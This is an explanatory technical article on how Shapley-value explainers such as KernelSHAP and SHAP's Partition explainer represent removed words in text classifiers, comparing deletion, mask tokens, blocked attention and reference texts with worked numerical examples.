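# How missing words are represented in Shapley value explanations of text models

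## What SHAP computes for a sentence, and where missing words come in

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. For a text model, the words of the input replace the people, and the model's output replaces the profit. Each word's share of the output is called its attribution. Developers use attributions to check whether a model relies on the wrong words. There are also legal reasons to explain predictions: Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation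 and the adverse action notices of the United States' Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

To compute the attributions, SHAP software runs the model on many versions of the text in which some words are missing. A text model has no natural input that means "nothing is known about this word". Whoever explains the model must therefore choose what to put in place of a missing word, and that choice affects the attributions and can even change their sign.

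### Tokens, classifiers and outputs

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a documentation page for its Transformers software library, states that the faster tokenizers can also map each token back to the characters it came from. An explainer needs this map to remove a piece of the sentence and to display a score in the right place.

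The classifier turns the sequence of tokens into a probability for each category. For a review x, let f(x) be the probability of "positive". Some users prefer to explain the log-odds, which the SHAP software also supports. The log-odds are a rescaled version of the probability on which effects add up more naturally. The choice of scale changes the numbers but not the procedure.

The user also chooses the units that receive attributions. A long word may consist of several tokens, and separate scores for its fragments are hard to interpret. A text-classification example in SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* uses a simple tokenizer that splits the string at spaces and punctuation, so that whole words receive the scores. Below, M is the number of words in the text.

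### The Shapley value

A coalition S is the set of words that one altered version of the text keeps; the other words count as absent. The value function v(S) is the model output that belongs to coalition S. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work on a given day. If the profit is known for every possible group of employees, the Shapley value determines what each of them should receive. For word i in a text with the word set N, the formula is

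$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket holds the change in output when word i joins the words in S, and the fraction in front is the weight given to that change. If the words of the sentence enter one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S enter before word i. The attribution is therefore the average change that word i causes over all orders of entry. In a three-word text, the weight is 1/3 when word i enters first, 1/3 when it enters last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which exactly one other word enters before it.

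The order-of-entry picture also explains why the attributions add up. Whatever the order, the output starts at v(no words) and ends at v(all words), and the individual changes bridge the whole distance. Their averages must do so too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=v(\text{all words})-v(\text{no words})$$

Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. They add two other requirements, consistency and "missingness". Consistency means that if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the word's attribution must not fall. Missingness means that a feature already absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero; despite its name, it does not concern the words that an explainer removes. Lundberg and Lee use earlier results from game theory to show that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution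 that satisfies all three requirements.

They also tested whether people divide credit in this way. In one task, 30 participants assigned credit for a sickness score to two symptoms. The score was 2 with both fever and cough, 5 with only one of them and 0 with neither. The Shapley value of each symptom is ½·[(5 − 0) + (2 − 5)] = 1, and the participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more than with two competing methods. The evidence is modest because it comes from two short stories, neither about text. More importantly for text models, the participants already knew from the story what the score would be with a single symptom, so they didn't have to work out what "fever absent" meant. The experiment supports the rule for dividing credit but doesn't show where the values of v(S) should come from.

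### From a model to a value function

The Shapley formula needs a value for every set of words, but a classifier accepts only texts. Chen and colleagues make this point in a heading, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games". Only v(all words) is available directly, since it is the output f(x) on the original sentence. Every other value requires a removal rule, which determines what the model receives in place of absent words. The explainer may delete them, replace them with a mask token (a special vocabulary item that stands for a hidden word) or insert substitute text.

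Missing words were easier to represent in older text classifiers. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and receives only a count for each word in its vocabulary. Lundberg and Lee describe the usual treatment of these inputs, where a kept word retains its count and an absent word gets a count of zero. Zero is an ordinary value for these classifiers because any document lacks most of the vocabulary. Current language models instead receive an ordered sequence. Removing a word from it means closing the gap, putting something else in the word's position, or hiding that position from the rest of the model, and none of these has as plain a meaning as a zero count.

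Lundberg and Lee proposed a general definition in which v(S) is the average output over inputs that share the kept words, with the other words replaced by ones that are likely given those kept. This is the conditional value function. After "not", for example, "bad" would appear among the replacements far more often than "of". Because such averages are hard to compute, they offered two simplifications. The first treats the features as independent, so replacements are drawn from the data regardless of the kept words. This gives the marginal value function. The second also treats the model as linear, so a single average input can stand in for all the replacements. Both assumptions fit language poorly because words depend strongly on their neighbours and a word's effect on a neural classifier varies with its context. Ordinary text also has no "average word". In practice, many explainers use a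 baseline, or reference text, which is one fixed input that represents "all words absent" and supplies the replacements.

### How KernelSHAP works

Even with a removal rule, the formula takes a lot of computation because a text of M words has 2^M coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten words and more than a billion for thirty. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, estimates the attributions by fitting a linear model to a sample of coalitions. The method needs no access to the classifier's internal workings and proceeds as follows.

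1. **Sample coalitions.** Write each coalition as a row of M ones and zeros, with a one for every word kept. As *RelShap* (2026) describes the procedure, KernelSHAP spreads its sampling probability over the possible coalition sizes and then over the subsets of each size. If the budget covers every coalition, it simply goes through all of them.

2. **Build the altered texts.** Apply the removal rule to each row. For "not bad" and the row (1, 0), deletion produces the text "not".

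3. **Run the model.** Record the output for each altered text as v(S). If the removal rule produces several replacement texts per coalition, average the outputs. SHAP's standard text tool, according to the documentation of the SHAP text masker, produces only one altered text per coalition and so does no averaging.

4. **Fit a linear model.** Find the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_M for which the sum g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M comes closest to the recorded outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 otherwise. "Closest" means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. A coalition that keeps s of the M words has the weight

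$$w(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

5. **Read off the attributions.** The fitted coefficient φᵢ is the attribution of word i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, with all coalitions in the fit, these coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. At s = 0 and s = M the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit must match the model exactly on the text with no words and on the full text. This fixes φ₀ at v(no words) and makes the attributions add up as the efficiency property requires. When KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random with probabilities proportional to w(s), the regression counts every draw equally because the sampling already accounts for the weights.

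The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. In a ten-word sentence, a coalition of one word has a weight of 9/(10·1·9) = 0.1, and so has a coalition of nine words. A coalition of five words has a weight of 9/(252·5·5), or about 0.0014. Although there are 252 five-word coalitions and only 10 one-word coalitions, the five-word coalitions have a total weight of 0.36, compared with 1 for the one-word coalitions. If KernelSHAP samples in proportion to these weights, about a fifth of its draws keep a single word. Covert and Lee (2020) show in *Improving KernelSHAP* that each feature is present in a random draw with probability exactly one half, however many features there are, so the altered sentences lack half their words on average.

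KernelSHAP is one of several estimators. SHAP's general interface can also add features in random orders and average the results, or group the features into a hierarchy. Hierarchical grouping produces Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that restricts which coalitions of features can form. A user who leaves the choice of algorithm on automatic may therefore run one other than KernelSHAP. All of these algorithms need the model's outputs for texts with missing words.

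### How LIME differs

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the other widely known method of this kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a year before SHAP. It too removes random words, runs the model and fits a linear model to the outputs. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) places both methods in a large class of methods that differ in how they remove information and how they summarise the effects. LIME gives more weight to altered texts that are closer to the full text. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the cosine distance between the altered text's row of ones and zeros and the full text's row, and σ is a width the designer picks. If k of M words remain, D equals 1 − √(k/M), which is about 0.05 when one word of ten is gone and 0.68 when nine are. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020)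 points out that the weight therefore depends only on how many words are gone, not on which ones. Nearly complete texts dominate the fit, whereas KernelSHAP gives nearly empty texts the same weight as nearly complete ones. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's settings heuristic and show that they do not recover the Shapley values, so LIME's coefficients need not add up to v(all words) − v(no words).

LIME has no special way to represent missing words either. In the version that *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses, the explainer selects some of the words in a document and replaces every occurrence of them with a token for unknown words. The issue was mild in Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known text example, because the classifier used single-word features, where a removed word is represented by a zero. The classifier separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism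 with 94% accuracy, but they found that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The finding was useful because it showed that the classifier should not be trusted.

### One phrase under three removal rules

The effect of the removal rule is easiest to see on a text of two words. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "not bad" a positive probability of 0.80. All outputs in this example are invented for the sake of the arithmetic and come from no actual model. With two words there are only two orders of entry, and the Shapley formula shrinks to

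φ(not) = ½·[(v(not) − v(none)) + (v(not bad) − v(bad))]

φ(bad) = ½·[(v(bad) − v(none)) + (v(not bad) − v(not))]

**Deletion.** The model receives "not", then "bad", then an empty text, and returns v(not) = 0.30, v(bad) = 0.05 and v(none) = 0.50.

φ(not) = ½·[(0.30 − 0.50) + (0.80 − 0.05)] = ½·[−0.20 + 0.75] = 0.275

φ(bad) = ½·[(0.05 − 0.50) + (0.80 − 0.30)] = ½·[−0.45 + 0.50] = 0.025

**Mask tokens.** A mask token now stands in each vacant position. The outputs are v(not) = 0.40, v(bad) = 0.20 and v(none) = 0.70.

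φ(not) = ½·[(0.40 − 0.70) + (0.80 − 0.20)] = ½·[−0.30 + 0.60] = 0.15

φ(bad) = ½·[(0.20 − 0.70) + (0.80 − 0.40)] = ½·[−0.50 + 0.40] = −0.05

When the reference text is "quite okay", "quite" replaces an absent "not" and "okay" replaces an absent "bad". The model outputs 0.10 for "not okay", 0.05 for "quite bad" and 0.60 for "quite okay".

φ(not) = ½·[(0.10 − 0.60) + (0.80 − 0.05)] = ½·[−0.50 + 0.75] = 0.125

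φ(bad) = ½·[(0.05 − 0.60) + (0.80 − 0.10)] = ½·[−0.55 + 0.70] = 0.075

| Removal rule | v(not) | v(bad) | v(none) | Attribution of "not" | Attribution of "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.30 |
| Mask tokens | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Reference text "quite okay" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.20 |

Every row uses the same classifier and review, but "bad" counts slightly in favour of a positive verdict with deletion and against one with mask tokens. Its attribution is the average of two large effects that nearly cancel. "Bad" lowers the output sharply on its own and raises it by a similar amount after "not", so a small change in one output can change the attribution's sign. With deletion, the attribution would be negative if the output for "not" alone were 0.36 instead of 0.30.

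The sums differ as well, because each rule has its own starting point. With deletion, the two attributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the output of 0.80 and a starting point of 0.50. With mask tokens, they add up to 0.10, because the starting point is 0.70. Chen and colleagues stress that every variant satisfies the Shapley axioms for its own value function, and warn against confusing axioms about the value function with axioms about the model. The uniqueness theorem guarantees one correct answer for each value function, so it gives no basis for choosing between the rows of the table.

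KernelSHAP gives the same values. For M = 2 and s = 1, the weight is 1/(2·1·1) = ½ for both one-word coalitions. With deletion, the fit has to start at 0.50 and its two coefficients have to add up to 0.30. The weighted squared error is smallest when the coefficients are 0.275 for "not" and 0.025 for "bad". The fit then predicts 0.775 for "not" alone and 0.525 for "bad" alone, far from the classifier's outputs of 0.30 and 0.05. A sum of separate word effects cannot represent how "not" reverses the meaning of "bad", so even exact Shapley values may poorly describe a model's behaviour on the altered texts.

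LIME would assign different values to the words from the same four outputs. At its default width, it gives the empty text almost no weight. If the fit ignores that text and applies no penalty to the coefficients, the linear model fits the other three outputs exactly, with coefficients of about 0.75 for "not" and 0.50 for "bad". These add up to 1.25, and the linear model's implied output for the empty text is −0.45, which is not a possible probability.

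### Sampling error and the removal rule

A SHAP score for a real sentence can be wrong because of how words are removed or because of how the Shapley values are estimated. Chen and colleagues organise their survey of 24 algorithms around this distinction between feature removal and estimation.

KernelSHAP's estimates are noisy when it evaluates only some of the coalitions. The SHAP documentation gives the default number of model runs per explanation as 2M + 2,048 and notes that more samples lower the variance. This budget is enough to cover every coalition for a text of up to eleven words. A twenty-word text has more than a million coalitions, and the default budget of 2,088 runs covers about one in 500. Since version 0.47.0, the default settings also select the top ten features, a form of regularisation that reduces variance but introduces some bias, so a user with a longer text should check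 this setting before interpreting a score of zero.

Covert and Lee prove that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the correct Shapley values as the sample grows. They find that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n for n samples, so four times as many model runs halve the typical error. They also recommend pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of words that the coalition leaves out. On four tabular datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about nine on average, with a range from 2.5 to nearly 14. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps and includes a small numerical example in which 256 samples produce very accurate estimates on average.

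Estimation noise is separate from the effect of the removal rule. The "not bad" example uses all four coalitions, so it has no estimation noise, yet different removal rules still give three different answers. Covert and Lee suggest that sampling can stop once the largest standard deviation is below, for instance, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. For "not bad" with deletion, that gap is 0.25, so the tolerance would be 0.0025. Switching from deletion to mask tokens changes the attribution of "not" by 0.125, fifty times that tolerance. A confidence interval around a SHAP score would not reveal this change, because it measures how far the estimate might be from the Shapley value of one value function.

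Some software documentation qualifies the claim that SHAP values are exact. R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*, which covers a package for the statistical language R, describes values for up to eight features as "exact regarding the selected background data", meaning the set of real inputs that the user has chosen as a source of replacements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes KernelSHAP's correctness as dependent on the value function that produces the outputs used in the regression.

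The split also suggests how to compare removal rules fairly. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark on time series such as heart recordings and sound clips rather than text, uses the same estimator and list of coalitions for every method. With up to twelve features, it evaluates all coalitions, 4,096 at most, which removes the sampling error. Only the rule for absent features varies, so any difference in the attributions must come from that rule. A comparison on text that changes both the estimator and the removal rule cannot separate their effects.

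### Texts that real data would not contain

Much of the debate about removal rules concerns whether the altered inputs resemble real ones. The data manifold is the region of input space where real inputs lie. For reviews, this is the tiny, highly structured subset of all possible word strings that people might actually write. An off-manifold input is one that the data would practically never contain. An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlikely under the distribution on which a specific model was trained or fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task). The two categories often coincide, but a well-formed restaurant review is real text and may still be out of distribution for a classifier trained only on film reviews.

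The problem is simplest in tabular data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that uses body weight and body mass index (BMI). A conditional value function uses only BMI values that are plausible for the person's known weight, and so stays on the manifold, whereas a marginal one may combine a heavy person's weight with a very light person's BMI. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes that single reference values can also create unrealistic cases, and that replacements that respect the dependencies between features are more realistic but take more computation.

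In the "not bad" example, the reference text produces ordinary phrases, "not okay" and "quite bad". Deletion produces "not", which hardly anyone would submit as a complete review, and an empty text. The mask-token rule produces strings that no reviewer writes. The classifier still returns a probability for each of these texts. If its training data included nothing similar, training never corrected its output for such texts, and a figure such as 0.70 for a text of only mask tokens may reflect a quirk of the model more than the absence of information. KernelSHAP cannot distinguish the two and uses the figure as v(no words), one of the two values that its regression must match exactly.

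## Deleting a word, writing a mask token or blocking attention

Many text classifiers add a small classification layer to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or to a related model. BERT processes all the words of a text at once, so a change at one position can affect how it processes every other word.

A worked example in SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* shows how much the removal rule can matter for one short text. The classifier is DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For "I like this movie." it returns log-odds of 5.16 for "positive", a probability of 0.994. When two mask tokens replace "like" and "this", the log-odds fall to 0.60, a probability of 0.65. When a single "..." replaces the same two words, they fall only to 4.22, a probability of 0.985. Removing "like this" therefore reduces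 the log-odds by 4.56 with mask tokens but by only 0.94 with "...". The kept words are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the explainer fills the gap.

### From the sentence to the output

A BERT tokenizer splits "I like this movie." into five tokens: "i", "like", "this", "movie" and the full stop. It adds a start token and, at the end, a separator token, making seven positions numbered 0 to 6, with "movie" at position 4. For each position, the model looks up two vectors (lists of numbers), one for the token and one for the position number, adds them together and rescales the sum. The original BERT adds a third vector, which marks whether a token belongs to the first or second text of a pair.

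The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from all positions and uses it to update its own vector. This operation has the name attention. The weight that position i gives to position j is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+m_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il}+m_l)}$$

where s_ij is a score for how relevant position j is to position i, and m_j is normally zero. The weights add up to 1, so anything that occupies a position takes some weight away from the others. In a standard BERT classifier, the classifying layer uses only the final vector at the start token. The word "like" can therefore influence the verdict only if the start token reads it, either directly or through other positions that have read it.

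### Deletion

Deleting "like" and "this" leaves "I movie." The sequence shrinks from seven positions to five, and "movie" moves from position 4 to position 2, next to "I". Nothing in the input indicates that words were removed. The remaining words may also form a new statement. Deleting "hardly" from "hardly a good film" leaves "a good film", which the classifier processes as a complete, favourable review.

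The shift in position matters because BERT-style models use word order. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a small classifier could identify grammatical features, such as the tense of a verb, from the model's vectors. Shuffling the words around the target word lowered average accuracy for multilingual BERT from 90.4% to 84.6%. Deletion is milder than shuffling because the remaining words keep their order, and only their position numbers and the distances between them change.

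An explainer can delete characters from the text or token IDs from the sequence. If it deletes characters, the tokenizer has to split the shortened text again and may form different tokens from the remaining characters. If it deletes token IDs, the other tokens stay the same, but a fragment from the end of a word may now follow an unrelated word. BERT's vocabulary has separate entries for pieces that begin a word and pieces that continue one, so the fragment appears to continue the wrong word.

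### Mask, unknown-word and padding tokens

Replacing each removed token with a mask token keeps the other tokens in their positions. When "like" and "this" are masked, the sequence still has seven positions and "movie" stays at position 4. The input no longer contains the two words, but it still shows that there were two tokens between "I" and "movie".

The model may also recover some of the information that masking was meant to remove, because a mask token represents an unknown word more than an absent one. In pretraining, BERT learned to predict the word behind each mask token from the surrounding text. The vector it computes at a masked position can therefore contain a prediction of the missing word, which attention can pass to the start token.

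If each token of a word is replaced with its own mask token, the number of masks also shows how many tokens the word had. Multilingual BERT split the words that Acs and colleagues studied into 3.1 tokens on average. They hid each such word with a single mask token because they had found in early experiments that using one mask per token made a negligible difference. That result concerns the accuracy of grammatical classifiers over whole test sets and may not hold for the output on a single sentence.

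BERT's vocabulary also contains an unknown-word token, which the tokenizer uses when it cannot build a string from known pieces, for instance because the string contains a rare symbol. Replacing a word in "I like this movie." with this token would preserve length and positions, as the mask token does. A word split into several pieces would shrink to one position if the explainer replaced the whole word at once. The two tokens differ mainly in what the model learned about them, since the mask token marked a word to predict and the unknown-word token stood for text that the vocabulary could not represent. The unknown-word token is rare in English because the vocabulary can build most words from pieces. Its vector reflects those rare uses and is not a neutral value.

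Software usually processes several texts together and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. A list called the attention mask stops the other positions from reading the padding. If an explainer replaces "like" and "this" with padding tokens, the result depends on how the software builds that list. The code in SHAP's example on emotion classification pads each text to 128 tokens and blocks every position whose token number is zero, the number of BERT's padding token, so it would also block a padding token in the middle of a sentence. Other code might leave that position readable, and the model would then use a vector that it almost never read during training.

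### Zero vectors and blocked attention

An explainer with access to the model's internals can bypass the vocabulary and set the token vectors of "like" and "this" to zero. The sequence keeps its seven positions, and these two are not empty because the model still adds the position vectors and rescales the result. Other positions still attend to them, and even a relevance score of zero enters the attention formula as exp(0) = 1. Unlike a word count of zero, a zero vector in BERT has no particular meaning from training, and it need not match the vector of any vocabulary item.

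Blocking attention prevents the other positions from using information from positions 2 and 3. The explainer sets m_j to minus infinity, or in practice to a very large negative number, at those two positions. Their attention weights become zero, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 1. If the start token had given equal weight to all seven positions, each remaining weight would rise from 1/7 to 1/5. The block has to apply in every layer. If it began only in the second layer, the vector for "movie" would already contain information about "like" from the first, and other positions could still use it. If a classifier averages the final vectors of all positions instead of using the start token, the explainer must also leave the blocked positions out of that average.

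Blocking a position resembles deleting it because no other position can read it, but the surviving words keep their original position numbers. In a BERT-style model, blocking "like" and "this" throughout the model gives the same output, apart from rounding, as deleting them while still assigning number 4 to "movie". Ordinary deletion assigns it number 2. Blocking therefore leaves a jump in the numbering from 1 to 4 where the words are missing. BERT's usual training blocks only padding at the end of a text, so gaps in the middle are as unlike its training inputs as long runs of mask tokens are.

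| Rule for "like" and "this" | Positions | Position of "movie" | Trace of the missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5 | 2 | none |
| One mask token for each | 7 | 4 | two mask tokens |
| One mask token for both | 6 | 3 | one mask token, so their number is lost |
| One "..." for both | 8 | 5 | three full stops |
| Unknown-word tokens | 7 | 4 | two unknown-word tokens |
| Padding tokens, left readable | 7 | 4 | two padding tokens |
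| Zero token vectors | 7 | 4 | two readable positions without a word |
| Blocked attention | 7, of which 5 are readable | 4 | a gap in the numbering |

In the row for "...", BERT's tokenizer makes each of the three dots a separate token. These three tokens replace two words, so the altered text is longer than the original. SHAP's comparison between two mask tokens and "..." therefore changes the filler, the length and the position of "movie" at once. It shows that the choice of replacement matters, but not which of these changes accounts for the gap between 0.60 and 4.22.

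### Why the mask token is only partly familiar

The mask token seems like the natural choice for BERT because the model was trained on text containing it. Acs and colleagues give the masking rate as 15% of tokens, but in the original recipe this is the share of tokens that BERT had to predict. The recipe replaced 80% of these with mask tokens and either changed the others to random words or left them as they were, so about 12% of all tokens were masked. In a 100-token passage, that left about 88 unmasked tokens from which to predict the rest.

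Fine-tuning then trains the model to classify sentiment in ordinary reviews, which contain no mask tokens. This changes the layers that process the mask token's vector, but the training loss doesn't measure how they now process it. The classifying layer also never learns which sentiment to predict for a partly masked review.

SHAP combines this unfamiliar task with masking rates far higher than in pretraining. Covert and Lee's result implies that KernelSHAP hides half the words on average. Its regression must also match two outputs exactly, one of which comes from a text with every word hidden. In a short text, masking a single token can exceed the pretraining rate, since one of the five tokens in "I like this movie." is 20%. Measuring how far such inputs distort predictions requires tests on trained classifiers.

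### What SHAP's Text masker does

The SHAP library's Text masker builds an altered text for each coalition. According to the SHAP documentation, it uses the model tokenizer's mask token by default. If the tokenizer has none, as is common for models that generate text, it writes "..." instead. The user can also supply a different string or token number.

The masker returns a string unless the user asks for token numbers, and the classifier's tokenizer then splits that string again, so spacing can affect the result. In SHAP's example, the masker removes the space after "this" along with the word, leaving no space between the second mask token and "movie". BERT's tokenizer separates the two anyway. But when the masker hides only the first piece of a longer word, the tokenizer may treat the remaining piece, which now follows a mask token, as the start of a new word. A token that the coalition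 was supposed to keep is then replaced by a different vocabulary item. Scoring whole words avoids this problem.

Another setting controls whether the masker collapses a run of hidden tokens into one mask token. The documentation lists "auto" as the default without defining it, but two of SHAP's published examples show its effect. DistilBERT's tokenizer has a mask token, and the masker left the two neighbouring mask tokens in "I like this movie." separate. The emotion example uses a tokenizer without a mask token, so "..." stands for hidden words. Its base value, SHAP's term for the output when the entire text is hidden, or v(no words), is −1.84234 for "sadness" in three texts of 4, 21 and 10 words. If each hidden word had its own "...", the three fully hidden texts would differ in length and would be unlikely to produce the same output to five decimals, so "auto" must have reduced each text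 to one "...". Users can set the option to true or false to be sure of the behaviour.

Without collapsing, the base value depends on the length of the text. In the DistilBERT example, the first two reviews have base values of 0.437 and 0.461 on the probability scale. Older debugging notes in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, record a base value of 0.334 for the same classifier. According to their log, this is the output for a text of eleven mask tokens, although the notes interpret it as the average score of a whole dataset, which is close to its meaning for many tabular explanations. The attributions add up to the difference between the full output and the base value, so two reviews with equal outputs can have different attribution totals just because one is longer.

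### The Partition explainer and Owen values

In an older copy of SHAP's *_explainer.py*, the general interface's automatic setting selects the Partition explainer for text if the masker can group the tokens, as the standard Text masker can. The Partition explainer also appears in the progress messages of the DistilBERT example. The interface does not use KernelSHAP for text classifiers, and the SHAP documentation does not list KernelSHAP among the algorithms the interface offers.

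This explainer first arranges the tokens in a tree, where neighbouring tokens form small groups and small groups form larger ones, up to the whole text. The scores are Owen values, which the explainer computes by dividing the credit between the two halves of the text, then between the two parts of each half, and so on down to single tokens. Groups outside the one being divided are either entirely present or entirely absent.

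The Owen value differs from the ordinary Shapley value if, for example, the tree splits "I like this movie" into the pairs "I like" and "this movie". To score "like", the Shapley formula compares the output with and without it in eight contexts, one for each possible set of the other three words. The empty and full contexts have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The Owen value uses only the four contexts in which "this" and "movie" are both present or both absent, with a weight of 1/4 each: no other words, "I" alone, "this movie", and all three.

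According to the SHAP documentation, this restriction makes the number of model runs needed for an exact answer grow with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, rather than exponentially as in KernelSHAP. The two kinds of value are the same for linear models but can differ when words interact, as "not" and "bad" do. A KernelSHAP score and a default SHAP score for the same word may therefore disagree even with the same mask token and no sampling error.

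According to the documentation, a group's total credit does not depend on how its members behave when the explainer separates them. This helps with fixed phrases, whose parts make little sense alone. The total still depends on the classifier's output when mask tokens fill the rest of the text, so grouping still needs a good removal rule.

The debugging notes make it possible to follow the calculation for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The tree's main division falls after the exclamation mark. The outputs, converted to log-odds, are 8.78 for the full text, −0.69 for mask tokens only, 8.45 when only the first half remains and −3.03 when only the second half remains. The credit of each half is the average of its effect without and with the other half:

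φ(first half) = ½·[(8.45 + 0.69) + (8.78 + 3.03)] ≈ 10.47

φ(second half) = ½·[(−3.03 + 0.69) + (8.78 − 8.45)] ≈ −1.00

The explainer continues to divide the groups with the largest effects first until it reaches its limit on model runs, which is 500 by default in versions 0.39 and 0.40. It then splits the credit of each undivided group equally among its tokens. All six tokens of "if you have no taste." receive −0.167, so "no" and "taste" have the same score as the full stop. "Great" and "movie" receive 3.89 each. KernelSHAP's default limit would have been high enough to cover all 2,048 coalitions of the eleven tokens and allow a separate score for each token.

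The current example in SHAP's documentation shows the same effect on longer reviews. In one, the nine tokens of "am willing to put up with a lot." share a credit of 0.016. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, credit often stays with groups, and this suits text because credit for a continuous stretch makes sense. The text plot marks such groups, but anyone who exports the scores token by token loses that information. Equal scores on neighbouring tokens may then mean only that the explainer never separated them.

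### Exact values from 512 masked versions

Another way to limit the computation is to use fewer players. Acs and colleagues did this to learn where in a sentence multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model, get grammatical information. Their 247 tasks cover 42 languages, and each concerns one feature of one word class, such as the tense of English verbs. For each task they left the language model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its vectors for the target word.

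The players in the calculation are nine positions relative to the target word: the target itself, each of the three words before and after it, and the two groups of words farther away on either side. Nine players form 2^9 = 512 coalitions, so each task required 512 masked versions, and all 247 tasks required 126,464 for each model. A mask token replaced each token in an absent position. The calculation covered every coalition, so the Shapley values have no error from sampling coalitions.

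Their value function also differs from SHAP's. It is the model's accuracy over the task's test sentences for each coalition, rescaled so that the fully masked version counts as 0% and the full sentence as 100%. For multilingual BERT, the target word accounts for 58.9% of the total on average, the words before it for 24.3% and the words after it for 16.7%. But the shares can vary widely by task. For the grammatical case of Hindi proper nouns, the following word contributes more than 70% and the noun itself about −12%, which Acs and colleagues attribute to Hindi word order.

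Acs and colleagues could also check whether their mask tokens removed the information. With every token masked, accuracy was very close to that of always guessing the most common answer, which is what a classifier without information should achieve. The explanation of a single review has no comparable check, because nobody knows the correct output for a review with no words. Training may also have helped. In a related set of tests, Acs and colleagues masked words in both the training and the test sentences. If they did the same for the Shapley values, the small classifiers could learn from sentences with mask tokens, whereas an ordinary sentiment classifier has no such training before SHAP is applied to it.

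## Reference texts and background samples

A string of mask tokens is one possible reference text. Any other text can serve as one if it has a counterpart for each word of the original. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting method Baseline Shapley. For a text x and a reference text x′, its value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

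The model receives the words in S from the original text and everything else from the reference, so each coalition takes one model run.

A background sample replaces the single reference with a set D of real inputs. The explainer builds one altered input from each member of D and averages the outputs, which gives the marginal value function:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D} f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

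Here v(no words) is the model's average output on the background sample. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the attributions equal the mean of the baseline Shapley values produced by each member of D alone. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives the same result for the regression behind KernelSHAP, where the explainer can average the outputs first and fit the linear model once.

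### The independence assumption

The marginal average is the first of the two simplifications that Lundberg and Lee made to the conditional value function. It rests on the assumption that features are independent:

$$E\bigl[f(x_S;X_{N\setminus S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\;\approx\;E\bigl[f(x_S;X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

The left side draws replacements conditional on x_S, while the right side draws them independently of x_S. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two sides lead to the same attributions when the features are independent. Independence may be a tolerable approximation for a table whose columns are only weakly related.

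The marginal average fails for text because it can combine words that don't fit together. Suppose the review is "too slow" and the background consists of "too long" and "well made". If the explainer keeps "too", the conditional average uses only "too long", because "made" never follows "too" in this background. The marginal average gives "too long" and "too made" equal weight. In a longer sentence with half its words replaced, such mismatches can occur wherever a kept word is next to a replacement.

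Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, tried random replacements on the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned BERT classifier labels negative. As the number of samples grew, the method consistently ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but it still misplaced "plot" and "but" in most cases. This evidence is thin because it concerns one sentence, and the ranking Lu treats as correct is the one that scored best in a quantitative comparison of rankings that language researchers had proposed.

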